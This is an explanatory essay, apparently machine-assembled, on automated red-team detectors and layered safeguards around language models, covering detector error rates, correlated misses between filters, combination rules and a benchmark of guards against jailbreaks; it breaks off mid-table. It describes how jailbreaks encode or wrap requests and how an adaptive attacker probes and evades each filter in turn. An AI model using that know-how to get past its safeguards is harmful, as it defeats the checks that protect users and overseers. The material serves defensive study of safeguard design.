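# Automated red-team detectors as one part of a layered AI safety system

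## What an automated red-team detector does, and why one is not enough

An automated red-team detector is a classifier that recognises harmful requests to an AI system, or harmful answers from it. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose, with its owner's consent, to find its failures before an outsider does. In automated red teaming, software does most of that work. A program, usually a language model, writes many test attacks, and the detector picks out the ones that succeeded. After release, developers often also use the same detector to screen real users' messages and block those it scores as harmful.

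A common view is that such a detector should be one component of a safeguard stack, meaning all the protective components around one model. A second component may or may not catch what the first one misses, and it will probably block some additional harmless requests. It is also unclear whether anyone can guarantee much about the stack as a whole. Answering these questions requires knowing how a detector works and where it goes wrong.

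### The red-teaming loop

The method goes back to Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, a paper from the AI company DeepMind. Earlier teams had relied on people to write test attacks by hand, which cost money and limited the variety. Perez and colleagues replaced the writers with a loop of three steps:

1. A generator, itself a language model, writes test questions.
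2. The target model, the one under examination, answers each question.
3. A detector scores each answer and marks the harmful ones as failures.

"Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models" describes a test of a chatbot built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The detector was a much smaller version of Gopher, trained on conversations in which paid workers had tried to provoke chatbots. A generator model wrote half a million questions for the chatbot. The detector classified 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive, far more failures than a team of writers could have collected by hand.

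The loop can also use the detector's scores to train the generator, so those scores determine what the generator learns to look for. Perez and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, and rewarded the generator whenever the detector scored a reply as offensive. The success rate rose above 40%, but the questions became less varied. The word "invisible" appeared in 78% of them, because the generator had learned to repeat one kind of question that worked.

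Current versions keep the three steps and aim them at harder targets. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, ran the loop at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia against financial-services applications that already had filters around them. In each of 50 rounds, the generator wrote twelve attacks on each of four goals. A scorer rated each response's compliance with the bank's policy from 0 to 1, and training then favoured the attacks that had done best among those with the same goal. When the team checked early results by hand, they found that the rewards overstated the number of real breaches. The scorer had credited some attacks even though the responses did not break the relevant policy.

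### Two jobs and two kinds of error

Before a model is released, developers use a detector to measure how often the model gives harmful answers. The detector's mistakes make that measurement less accurate, but there is time to check them. After release, the detector is used to block harmful answers as they occur, so a mistake either lets one through or turns away an innocent user.

Most detectors produce a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the system blocks. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that the detector lets through. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that go unanswered. Suppose, with invented figures, that a service receives 10,000 requests and that 100 of them are harmful:

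| Threshold | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, let through | Harmless, blocked | Harmless, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 20 | 99 | 9,801 |
| Low | 95 | 5 | 495 | 9,405 |

Lowering the threshold cuts the miss rate from 20% to 5% but raises the false refusal rate from 1% to 5%. The operator stops 15 more harmful requests and refuses 396 more harmless ones. Harmless requests are so much more common than harmful ones that they make up most of what the detector blocks at either setting.

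Automated detectors can make one kind of error more often than another. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, used a group of language models to judge answers for an industry benchmark and calibrated the group against human judgments. They found that such judges tended to class safe answers as unsafe. Researchers can allow for this bias in a benchmark if they measure it, but a filter with the same bias on a live service would turn away harmless users.

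The same two errors distort any success rate that a red team reports. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the relation out. If a share α of attacks truly succeeds, then on average

measured success rate = hit rate × α + false alarm rate × (1 − α),

where the hit rate is one minus the miss rate, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless answers that the detector flags. Take a model that truly fails in 1% of cases and a detector with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate. The measured figure comes to 5.85%, nearly six times the truth, and false alarms account for most of it. Chouldechova and colleagues also give the example of two systems that both fail half the time. A judge that is right about 80% of the answers from each can still report 60% for one and 46% for the other, if its mistakes on the two systems are of different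 kinds.

An attack success rate means little unless the reader knows which detector produced it and how that detector errs. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared a purpose-built classifier with general language models acting as judges. The two kinds of judge produced systematically different success rates for the same answers, and they erred in opposite directions. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a case in which the attack that appeared most successful was the least successful after correction for false alarms.

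### The rest of the stack

A detector works alongside several other components. Developers can remove harmful material from the training data, so that the model has less of it to repeat. Perez and colleagues traced one offensive joke from their model to 546 copies in its training data. Further training makes the model itself more likely to refuse harmful requests. An input filter scores the request before the model answers, and an output filter scores the answer before the user reads it. A probe is a small detector that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, instead of its text. Account-level monitoring adds up what one customer does over days or weeks. Human reviewers examine cases that the software flags or cannot settle. Access limits restrict who may use the model, and how often. Incident response begins when the other measures have failed,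 and someone has to notice the failure, close the gap and deal with the account responsible.

### The argument against relying on one detector

The argument has four premises:

1. A detector receives only part of the interaction.
2. It learned from attacks that somebody thought to generate.
3. For a given detector, fewer misses mean more false refusals.
4. An attacker will go looking for whatever it misses.

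Perez and colleagues supply evidence for all of them, although their main aim was to promote a tool. On partial information, they found that ready-made classifiers that ignored the earlier conversation had poor accuracy. In their longer simulated dialogues, offensive replies became more common as a hostile conversation went on, so a detector that scores single messages misses the most context when offensive replies are most likely. Some harms can't be seen in any single message. When Perez and colleagues asked the chatbot the same questions about many different groups of people, the share of offensive replies varied greatly from group to group, a bias that shows up only in the averages.

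Training examples come from people or programs, and both produce some kinds of examples more than others. Perez and colleagues listed the 100 noun phrases that most often accompanied offensive replies in their tests, and 37 of these never occurred in the dataset that human attackers had produced. Automation does not solve the problem, because a biased generator covers some topics thinly. A detector for hate speech also will not detect misinformation, however many examples of hate speech its makers collect.

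The table above shows the trade-off between misses and false refusals. An operator can eliminate misses by refusing everyone. This trade-off applies to one detector at different thresholds, and a better detector can lower both error rates together.

An attacker makes all of this worse, because average error rates assume that nobody is choosing the inputs. Perez and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one success, while defenders have to deal with every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that simply repeating a request with a 1% chance of success per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries (1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98). Perez and colleagues also list several advantages that defenders have, including fuller access to the model, limits on how often outsiders can query it and the chance to test first. But these advantages come from the organisation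 and its other safeguards, not from the detector.

If the premises hold, any single detector will miss some harmful requests at any practical threshold. A second component will stop those requests only if it misses different ones. The two may well miss the same requests more often than they would by chance, which engineers call correlated failure.

### When the scorer is also the filter

In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) asked what red teaming is for if a team already has an efficient way to recognise a model's failures. The team could simply filter those failures out of the training data or the model's answers.

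There are two partial replies to this objection. The scorer may be too slow or too expensive to run on every live message, and finding failures helps developers repair the model itself, which may be better than blocking its answers indefinitely. These replies are much weaker when one classifier is both scorer and filter than when the scorer is something else, such as a panel of experts.

Casper and colleagues proposed starting without a classifier. They sampled the model's output, had people label it, trained a classifier on the labels and only then attacked the model. They tested this on a version of GPT-3, looking for false statements, with 20,000 sentences that people had labeled as true, false or neither according to common knowledge. For comparison, they ran the same attack with a classifier trained on an existing collection of true and false claims. This classifier marked 95% of the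 elicited answers as false, but the generator had found the classifier's weaknesses instead of the model's. The answers showed no apparent tendency to be false. They tended to be toxic text about violent events, and made no claims that could be true or false.

Anyone who reads a few of the flagged answers will notice false alarms of that sort, but misses are harder to notice because the detector doesn't flag them. If the target model gives 1,000 harmful answers during a test and the detector misses a tenth of them, the team records 900 failures. The team then installs the same detector as an output filter, with the same threshold, and repeats the test. The filter blocks 900 answers, and the detector scores the remaining 100 as harmless. The team therefore reports zero residual attack success, the share of attacks that still succeed against the complete stack, even though 100 harmful answers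 have reached the user. A red team can't find these misses by running more tests scored by the same detector, because the filter blocks every answer that the detector would count as harmful.

Training the generator by reward makes this worse. The generator gets no reward when the detector misses a harmful answer, so training steers it away from attacks that produce such answers.

An early study by the AI company Anthropic came close to this arrangement. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid 324 people to attack several versions of an AI assistant. In one version, a harmlessness model ranked sixteen candidate answers and passed on the two least harmful. A model of the same kind supplied one of the study's measures of attack success, and by that measure this version was the hardest to attack at every model size. One would expect that result,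 since the answers had been selected for their harmlessness scores. As a sensible precaution, the study also had the attackers rate their own success from 0 to 4, which provided a second measure that didn't depend on a harmlessness model.

Adding another automatic judge is cheaper than using human reviewers, and it helps to the extent that the new judge is independent. *AdversaBench* (2026) records a failure directly when several judges agree on it and sends split decisions to a further model. At the other extreme, one variant in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) lets the target model judge the attacks on itself. This is convenient, but a model that did not recognise a request as harmful may also fail to recognise that its own answer is harmful. Liu and colleagues trained a small judge on the verdicts of a large language model, Opus 4.8, which markedly improved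 agreement between the two. As they point out, this agreement does not show that the small judge is correct. They had also collected, by hand, cases in which Opus reported breaches that never took place, and a judge trained on such verdicts can learn the same mistakes.

Human attackers can find gaps outside the detector itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on filters for live services, reports that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could let attacks through, and concludes that periodic human red teaming must complement synthetic tests. Even with human red teaming, a test without failures is limited evidence of safety. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much such a test can show about a harm of a given frequency. Kaur audited eight test suites and found that current ones are large enough for common harms but several orders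 of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

### Trenches, cheese and the case for one good detector

The idea of layering protections because each one is unreliable is much older than AI. NRC's *Defense in Depth*, a short account by the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, starts with the French and German armies of the First World War, which dug connected lines of trenches so that an enemy could not break through in one attack. Engineers at the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, borrowed the language for their shielding walls, backup cooling and emergency crews. By 1965 the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission was applying "defense in depth" to civilian reactors. A later standard from the US Department of Energy, DOE's *Defense in Depth*, calls for layers so that nobody relies completely on any one of them, however good it is. Computer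 security also adopted the phrase, and the definition from the US standards institute NIST, which Fraunhofer's *Defence in Depth* reproduces, describes barriers that combine people, technology and operations.

The best-known picture of layered safety is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) compares each safeguard in a hospital or a power station to a slice of cheese. Every slice has holes that open, close and move, and an accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the drawing to a pub in 1987, where the nuclear engineer John Wreathall sketched overlapping planes on a paper napkin and Reason added the holes. The paper also reviews criticism that the model is simplistic and too general, but argues that risky industries still have good reason to use it.

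For AI safeguards, the picture has a different problem. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* notes that it draws attention to randomness rather than deliberate action. Someone attacking an AI service keeps probing until they find a way through, and may be able to work on one layer at a time. The trench is the better image here, because the people who dug it expected an enemy. Reason's account is still useful for its distinction between the immediate slip and "latent conditions", weaknesses that designers and managers build into a system long before anything happens. If two detectors learned from the same faulty data, that latent condition puts a hole in the same place in both slices.

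A serious opposing view is that effort is better spent on one strong detector than on several mediocre ones. Every component costs money and adds delay, and every component that can block also adds refusals. A long list of safeguards may also make people more confident than testing justifies.

An older experiment with image classifiers supports this. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether several weak defences against subtly altered pictures add up to a strong one. They examined three combinations, including two whose component defences were designed to cover each other's weaknesses. All three failed against attacks made with full knowledge of how they worked. Fooling the combination of three independently designed detectors required hardly more alteration to a picture than fooling the strongest detector alone. He, Wei and colleagues suggest this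 is because alterations that fool one defence often fool others.

The result deserves weight, but it comes from small images and from attackers who knew everything about the defence, and whether it carries over to language-model detectors has to be measured. Every component in those combinations also examined the same picture. He and colleagues did not test components that use different information, such as a limit on the number of attempts or a reviewer who reads a month of an account's history. Someone who favours the strong detector can also want other layers alongside it. The practical disagreement is over whether to spend the next month improving the best detector or adding something that fails in other ways, and the answer depends largely on how often the detector and the addition would miss the same attack.

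## What probability theory says about combining detectors

We can calculate the effect of overlapping misses. Suppose two detectors work under a veto rule, meaning either can block a request alone. A harmful request then gets through only if both miss it. The share of harmful requests that both miss is the joint miss rate.

### The joint miss rate

Let M₁ equal 1 when the first detector misses a harmful request and 0 when it catches it, and define M₂ in the same way for the second detector. The average of M₁ over all harmful requests is the first detector's miss rate, m₁, and its variance is m₁(1 − m₁). The product M₁M₂ equals 1 only when both detectors miss, so the joint miss rate is the average of that product. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, and the covariance is the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations. Therefore

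joint miss rate = m₁·m₂ + ρ·√(m₁(1 − m₁)·m₂(1 − m₂)).

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) gives the same identity for the safeguards around a language model. Simply multiplying the two miss rates assumes that ρ is zero.

If each detector misses 10% of harmful requests, the square root comes to 0.09, and the results are as follows:

| Correlation between misses (ρ) | Joint miss rate | Share of the first detector's misses that the second catches |
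|---|---|---|
| −0.11 | 0% | 100% |
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

The joint miss rate can't exceed the smaller of the two individual rates, because the better detector also misses every request that both miss. Its lower limit is zero, unless the individual miss rates add up to more than 100%.

The last column is the most useful for deciding whether to add a layer. As Alotaibi and Ahmed show, the second detector reduces the stack's misses by m₁ times its catch rate on the requests that the first detector missed, which can differ considerably from its catch rate on harmful requests in general. At ρ = 0.5, a detector that catches 90% of a test set catches only 45% of the harmful requests that the first one missed. That still cuts the misses nearly in half, so correlation alone is no reason to leave the second detector out.

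The best second detector to buy or build depends on which harmful requests each candidate misses, as well as how many. Suppose the first detector lets through 1,000 of 10,000 harmful requests. Candidate B misses only 500 of the 10,000, but all 500 are among the 1,000 that the first detector missed. Candidate C misses 3,000, but it does so independently of the first detector, so only about 300 of them are among the 1,000. Adding B therefore leaves 500 requests undetected, while adding C leaves about 300, even though C misses six times as many as B on its own. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) makes the same point about intrusion detectors, which are programs that watch a computer network for break-ins. The two products that rank highest individually are not necessarily the best pair.

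Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the correlation coefficient ρ can reach 1 only if the two detectors' miss rates are equal. Suppose one detector misses 10% of harmful requests, the other misses 2%, and everything the better one misses also gets past the weaker one. The weaker detector then adds nothing, yet ρ is only 0.43. If the miss rates were equal, a ρ of 0.43 would mean that the misses overlapped only partly. The identity assumes that both detectors score the same input, but in a real stack one layer may rewrite a request before the next layer receives it.

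### Why separately built detectors miss the same requests

An obvious way to try to make detectors' failures less correlated is to have separate teams build the detectors without talking to each other. Software engineers tried this decades ago with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification, all the versions run side by side, and a vote decides the output. Duplicate components had already worked well in hardware, where parts mostly wear out at different times, and engineers hoped that programs written separately would also fail separately.

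Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that we can't expect programs to fail independently, even if the teams that write them share nothing. Their model considers all the programs that teams might have written to a given specification. Each input x has a difficulty, θ(x), the share of those programs that fail on it. For detectors, the population would be all the detectors that teams might have built from the same brief, and θ(x) would be the share of them that miss request x.

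Now draw two detectors at random. For any one request they miss independently, so the chance that both miss it is θ(x)². The joint miss rate is the average of θ(x)² over all harmful requests, and the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

joint miss rate = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty.

A variance is never negative, so the joint miss rate is never below the product of the individual rates. Suppose half of all harmful requests are easy, with a difficulty of 0.02, and half are hard, with a difficulty of 0.18. Each detector then misses 10% overall. The joint miss rate is the average of 0.02² and 0.18², which is 0.0164, whereas multiplying the two overall rates would give 0.01.

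The extra misses occur because the requests that the first detector misses are mostly hard ones. Hard requests produce nine times as many misses, so the odds are nine to one that a missed request came from the hard half. The second detector therefore faces a harder mix than average and misses 16.4% of it instead of 10%. This happens even though neither team influenced the other and the two detectors' results are independent for any given request.

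Eckhardt and Lee prove that failures are independent only if every input is equally difficult, apart from inputs that never occur in practice. Harmful requests are unlikely to meet this condition, because some people ask for something forbidden in plain words, while others bury the request in pages of innocent text.

The gap can be far larger than in this example. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented case in which 99% of inputs cause no failures in any program and two rare inputs cause nearly all the failures. A single program fails with probability 0.0058. If two programs failed independently, both would fail with probability about 0.00003, but the true figure is 0.0037, about 110 times as high. Adding the second program removes roughly a third of the failures, whereas independence would imply removing almost all of them.

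The model can't predict the joint miss rate of two actual detectors. Estimating how difficult a request is would take many separately built detectors, and the results are averages over all the pairs that teams might have produced, so a particular pair may do better or worse. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that the dependence between two versions has to be measured. Some confusion comes from the word "independent", which people have used for teams that don't communicate, for the programs those teams write, and for the statistical property. Only statistical independence justifies multiplying the detectors' miss rates.

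### Deliberate differences

Eckhardt and Lee assume that every team works in the same way, so that whatever is hard for one is hard for the others. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption. If one team uses method A and another uses method B, each method has its own difficulty function, and

joint miss rate = (average of θ_A)·(average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

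Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two detectors built by different methods can miss the same request less often than independence would predict. Suppose method A produces detectors that miss 2% of harmful short messages and 18% of harmful long documents, method B produces detectors with the reverse rates, and the two kinds of request are equally common. Each detector misses 10% of harmful requests overall, so if their misses were independent, both would miss 1%. But the chance that both miss is 0.02 × 0.18 = 0.0036 for either kind of request, or 0.36%.

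It is less clear whether anyone can achieve a negative correlation on purpose. Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller found a negative correlation in data from one rather contrived experiment and a positive correlation in data from another. Littlewood and colleagues see no way at present to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. There is better support for a more modest conclusion, that if two methods are equally good on average and different inputs are difficult for each, a pair that mixes the methods should have fewer joint failures than a pair built with one method. This applies when one working version is enough, as under a veto rule. When two out of three versions have to be right, Littlewood and colleagues note that one can construct cases in which mixing methods makes the system worse.

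If method B's detectors miss far more than method A's, two detectors built with method A may outperform a mixed pair, despite the mixed pair's greater diversity.

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three levels of ambition. With "separation", designers keep the components away from common causes of failure, for instance by isolating the teams that build them. With "forced diversity", designers require the teams to use different methods, in the hope that their mistakes will differ. "Tailored diversity" requires more knowledge, because designers have to make each layer strongest against the threats most likely to get through the others. An AI developer who trains a second detector specifically on the first one's known misses is attempting tailored diversity.

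Overall miss rates are not enough for tailoring detectors to types of attack. Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring each detector separately on every type, which also gives an upper limit on the pair's miss rate without assuming independence. Within each type, the pair can't miss more attacks than the better detector does. In the example with short messages and long documents, the better detector for each type misses 2% of those attacks, so the pair misses at most 2% overall. If we knew only that each detector misses 10% on average, the upper limit would be 10%.

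### Tests with independently written programs

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reports the classic test of the independence assumption. They had 27 students at two universities each write their own version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran it on a million random cases and compared its output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

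Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when their individual failure rates would predict about 126 if they failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but occasionally gives wrong answers on a computer with limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. That mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another to fail 37 times, and the first program failed in all 37 of those cases too. Running the two together would have removed none of the 37 failures. This is the worst case of the joint-miss formula, in which the joint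 rate equals the smaller of the two rates.

Knight and Leveson did not conclude that multiple versions are useless. They had tested one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience. Littlewood and colleagues add that, in the same experiment, groups of three programs with a majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. But results varied a lot, and some single programs were more reliable than some groups of three.

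Two recent studies repeated the exercise with code written by AI. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, used the original missile specification with five coding agents, 23 underlying models and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced programs that passed the acceptance tests. On a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different agents for which a correlation could be calculated, 87 failed on exactly the same cases, so changing the agent often made no difference. The most common mistake was again geometric. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains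 them.

Voting among three of these programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but a single program with 10,469 failures accounted for more than half of all the failures in the pool, and a majority vote easily overrules one bad program. Voting improved little on the more typical failing programs. The 95th percentile fell only from 429 failures to 419, because a vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

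*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, covering 224 programming problems and twelve models. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and groups of five achieved 44%. When all the programs in a group came from one model, the figure fell below 30%. Varying the instructions to the model made almost no difference. Failures were more strongly correlated on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, than on ordinary cases.

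None of these programs was a detector, and a veto needs only one correct component rather than a majority, so the percentages don't carry over to safeguard stacks. Still, the results give good reason to doubt that two guard models with the same base model and different instructions make a useful pair. They also suggest that failures will overlap most on unusual inputs, which attackers are likely to try.

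### Vetoes, cascades and averages

The veto rule is only one way to combine two detectors. In a cascade, a cheap detector screens all the traffic and passes only suspicious requests to a costlier one, which decides whether to block. In score averaging, both detectors score everything and the system blocks whatever has an average score above a single threshold. The same two detectors can produce very different results under the three rules:

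| | Veto rule | Cascade | Score averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful request gets through if | both detectors miss it | either detector misses it | the average score is below the threshold |
| The system refuses a harmless request if | either detector flags it | both detectors flag it | the average score is above the threshold |
| Cost per request, if the detectors cost 1 and 3 units | about 4 units | 1.3 units, with 10% sent on | 4 units |

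Under a veto rule, a request is refused if either detector flags it, so false refusals can accumulate. If each of two detectors wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, together they refuse between 1% and 2% of them, or 1.99% if their errors are independent. The total is lower when both detectors wrongly flag the same requests. The best pair for a veto rule therefore makes the same mistakes on harmless requests but different mistakes on harmful ones.

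Because of these extra refusals, a pair of detectors should be compared with a single detector at a lower threshold. The detector in the earlier threshold table missed 20% of harmful requests at a 1% false refusal rate and 5% at a 5% rate. Two such detectors, each set to a 1% false refusal rate and with independent errors, miss 4% of harmful requests and refuse about 2% of harmless ones, so they do better on both measures than the single detector at its lower threshold. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, the pair misses 12%, and an operator who mainly cares about misses would do better with a single detector at the lower threshold.

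A cascade has the opposite weakness. A harmful request needs to get past only one of the two stages, so if each stage independently misses 10%, the cascade misses 19%. Requests that the first stage passes never reach the second, so the cascade's miss rate can't be lower than the first stage's. Operators therefore set a low threshold on the first stage, so that it misses little and sends on many harmless requests, which the second stage then clears. If both stages miss the same 10%, the cascade also misses 10%, because overlapping misses don't add to the total.

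The main attraction of a cascade is that it saves compute. If the first stage uses one unit per request and the second uses three but handles only 10% of requests, the average is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units. Running only the second detector on every request would take 3 units, and running both would take 4. Halving the compute used by the first stage would save 0.5 units per request on average, while halving that of the second would save only 0.15. These figures depend on most traffic looking harmless. If half of it looked suspicious, the average would rise to 2.5 units. The live-service filters in *Constitutional Classifiers++* use this kind of cascade.

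Averaging scores uses information that a veto discards. Suppose a veto rule blocks any request that either detector scores at 0.8 or more, and an averaging rule blocks any request with an average score of 0.6 or more. A request that scores 0.7 on both detectors passes the veto, but the averaging rule blocks it. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, the veto blocks the request, but the averaging rule lets it through because the average is 0.5. Averaging therefore suits cases in which both detectors respond weakly to the same evidence, and is less suitable when one specialises in something the other can't detect. It also requires the scores to mean roughly the same thing, and a score of 0.7 from one detector may correspond to a much higher chance of harm than 0.7 from another.

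The benefit of averaging also depends on correlation. If each score contains a random error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, then the error in the average of two scores has variance σ²(1 + ρ)/2. Averaging two scores halves the variance if the errors are independent, but reduces it by only a quarter if their correlation is 0.5. As the number of detectors grows, the variance approaches ρσ², because averaging removes the errors specific to each detector but not the error they all share.

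### One harmful request in 100,000

In the threshold table, one request in 100 was harmful, but the share may be far smaller on a real service. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful and a detector wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests. Out of 100,000 requests, it will flag about 50 harmless ones and at most one harmful one, so roughly 98% of its alarms will be false.

The same detector would look excellent on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. If it catches 90% of the harmful ones, more than 99.9% of its alarms are correct. Only the mix of requests differs between the two settings.

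How much the false alarms matter depends on what the service does after flagging a request. Refusing one harmless request in 2,000 may be acceptable if it blocks harm. Suspending an account because of a single alarm would be much harder to defend, since nearly every suspended customer would be innocent. Human review also becomes expensive, because a service with ten million requests a day would send its reviewers about 5,000 false alarms a day and at most 100 harmful requests.

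A second detector under a veto rule can add false alarms. If they fall on different requests from the first detector's, there are 100 for each harmful request instead of 50. Littlewood and Strigini list false alarms among the drawbacks of each added intrusion detector, along with the cost of owning it and the computing time it uses. Requiring a second stage to confirm each alarm has the opposite effect. If that stage wrongly confirms 2% of the harmless requests that reach it, one false alarm remains for each harmful request, although it will also clear some of the harmful ones. The 2% has to be measured on harmless requests that the first stage flagged, because these are the ones most likely to look harmful to any detector.

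### What detectors have in common

Because some cases are harder than others, detectors can fail together even when nothing links their makers, and in practice there usually are links. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) examines AI systems that write, protect and test software, and lists what they may share: training data, an underlying model, a training procedure or vendor, the surrounding tools, the method of checking and the standard they check against. Buying from two vendors removes only some of these links, because companies with separate management and finances can still license the same model or train on the same public text.

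Shared training data is one of the causes that stand out for detectors, since two detectors that learned from the same collection of known attacks will both be weak on attacks missing from it. Another is a shared base model. Developers often make a guard model by training an existing language model further, and two guard models built from the same base model will have the same gaps in language and knowledge. Ghanem cites work by Goel and colleagues which found that the mistakes of different language models are becoming more alike as the models become more capable, so using different base models may help less than it once did.

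Correlated misses are hardest to fix by adding detectors when they come from a shared definition of harm. Suppose every detector follows a written policy that omits a category containing 1% of harmful requests. Every detector will pass the requests in that category. If ten detectors had independent 10% miss rates on all other harmful requests, together they would in theory miss only one in ten billion of those, but the stack would still miss 1% of harmful requests overall. Testing won't reveal the gap if the testers label their examples according to the same policy.

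Alotaibi and Ahmed note that the safeguards in a stack are also linked by the model they all surround. A probe reads that model's activations, and some filters use its estimates of how likely a piece of text is. An unusual input that disturbs the model may therefore disturb several safeguards at once, even if their makers used different data and methods. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards, the safeguards did not fail independently.

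Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, raise the same issue for alignment strategies, the methods developers use to try to make a model itself safe. They ask whether these strategies fail independently or share failures. This matters for detectors because the model's own refusals are one layer of the safety system. If a developer uses the same examples of harm to train the model's refusals and the guard model, a request unlike any of those examples may get past both.

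Ghanem proposes checking any pair of components by dividing their observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected under independence. A ratio of 1 means independence, and a higher ratio means the components share weaknesses. Two detectors that each miss 10% and jointly miss 5.5% have a ratio of 5.5. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a similar ratio for cases with two or more failures was about 10. The ratio doesn't identify the cause, but it is easier to obtain than full information about how two vendors trained their products.

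### When an attacker chooses the request

Some security specialists object to using probabilities at all, because attacks are deliberate, not random. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the defender is still uncertain about which attack will come next, or when. This is a fair defence of reasoning with probabilities, but it doesn't justify trusting a particular miss rate, because every miss rate is an average over some mixture of requests, and attackers control that mixture.

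The two detectors that each miss 2% of easy requests and 18% of hard ones jointly miss 1.64% when the two kinds are equally common. Once attackers learn which requests are hard, they will send only those, and the joint miss rate will nearly double to 3.24% without any change to the detectors. The pair with opposite weaknesses jointly misses 0.36% of short messages and 0.36% of long documents, so attackers gain nothing by switching from one to the other.

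An adaptive attacker, who adjusts to the safeguards in place, can search for individual requests that work. If attempts succeed at random, getting past a single detector with a 10% miss rate takes ten attempts on average. Getting past two such detectors takes 100 if they are independent and about 18 if their correlation is 0.5. The figure of 100 holds only if the attacker learns nothing from failure. If the responses reveal which detector blocked an attempt, and the attacker can learn to evade one detector without losing the ability to evade the other, the average falls to 20 attempts, ten for each detector.

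Littlewood and Strigini illustrate the range of possibilities with the Internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find addresses and can stand in for one another. An attacker who has to guess a separate password for each server faces 13 times the work of breaking into one. But if all 13 share the same software defect, breaking into the other 12 takes little extra effort. The protection added by the extra servers therefore depends on whether an attack that works on one also works on the rest.

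The combination rule also affects what an attacker has to do. Under a veto rule, the attacker has to find a request that both detectors miss. In a cascade, the attacker only has to fool the first detector, which uses less compute. With score averaging, a very low score from one detector can cancel a fairly high score from the other.

The defender then needs to know whether any request passes every layer and whether an attacker can find it, rather than how many requests from some collection get through. Alotaibi and Ahmed warn that attacking each safeguard separately doesn't settle this. An attacker may defeat one filter with unusually fluent text and another with a different trick, while each filter would catch the request that fooled the other. Two detectors that both fail when attacked separately can therefore withstand attack when combined. Conversely, two detectors may share no misses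 among 10,000 test requests and still both miss a request outside the test set. An attacker needs to find only one such request, because they can send it again.

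## Fixed test sets: what single detectors and combinations miss

Using the formula for the joint miss rate requires measuring how much two detectors' misses overlap. The easiest way is to collect a fixed set of prompts, label each one as harmful or harmless, and run every detector on all of them.

### General models against specialised guards

Several companies offer specialised guards, which are detectors for harmful prompts or jailbreaks. A jailbreak is wording designed to get a forbidden request past a model's safeguards. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared five of these guards with six general-purpose language models. The general models had no extra training for the task and were only instructed to classify each prompt as harmful or benign.

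The test set, BELLS, has 990 plain prompts in eleven categories of harm, divided equally between benign, borderline and harmful. It also has more than 5,000 jailbreak versions, which encode the text, wrap it in a story or use wording refined by an attacking model. The tests took place in early 2025. Six of the eleven systems did as follows:

| System | Plain harmful prompts caught | Harmful prompts in jailbreaks caught | Plain benign prompts flagged |
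|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (general) | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (general) | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
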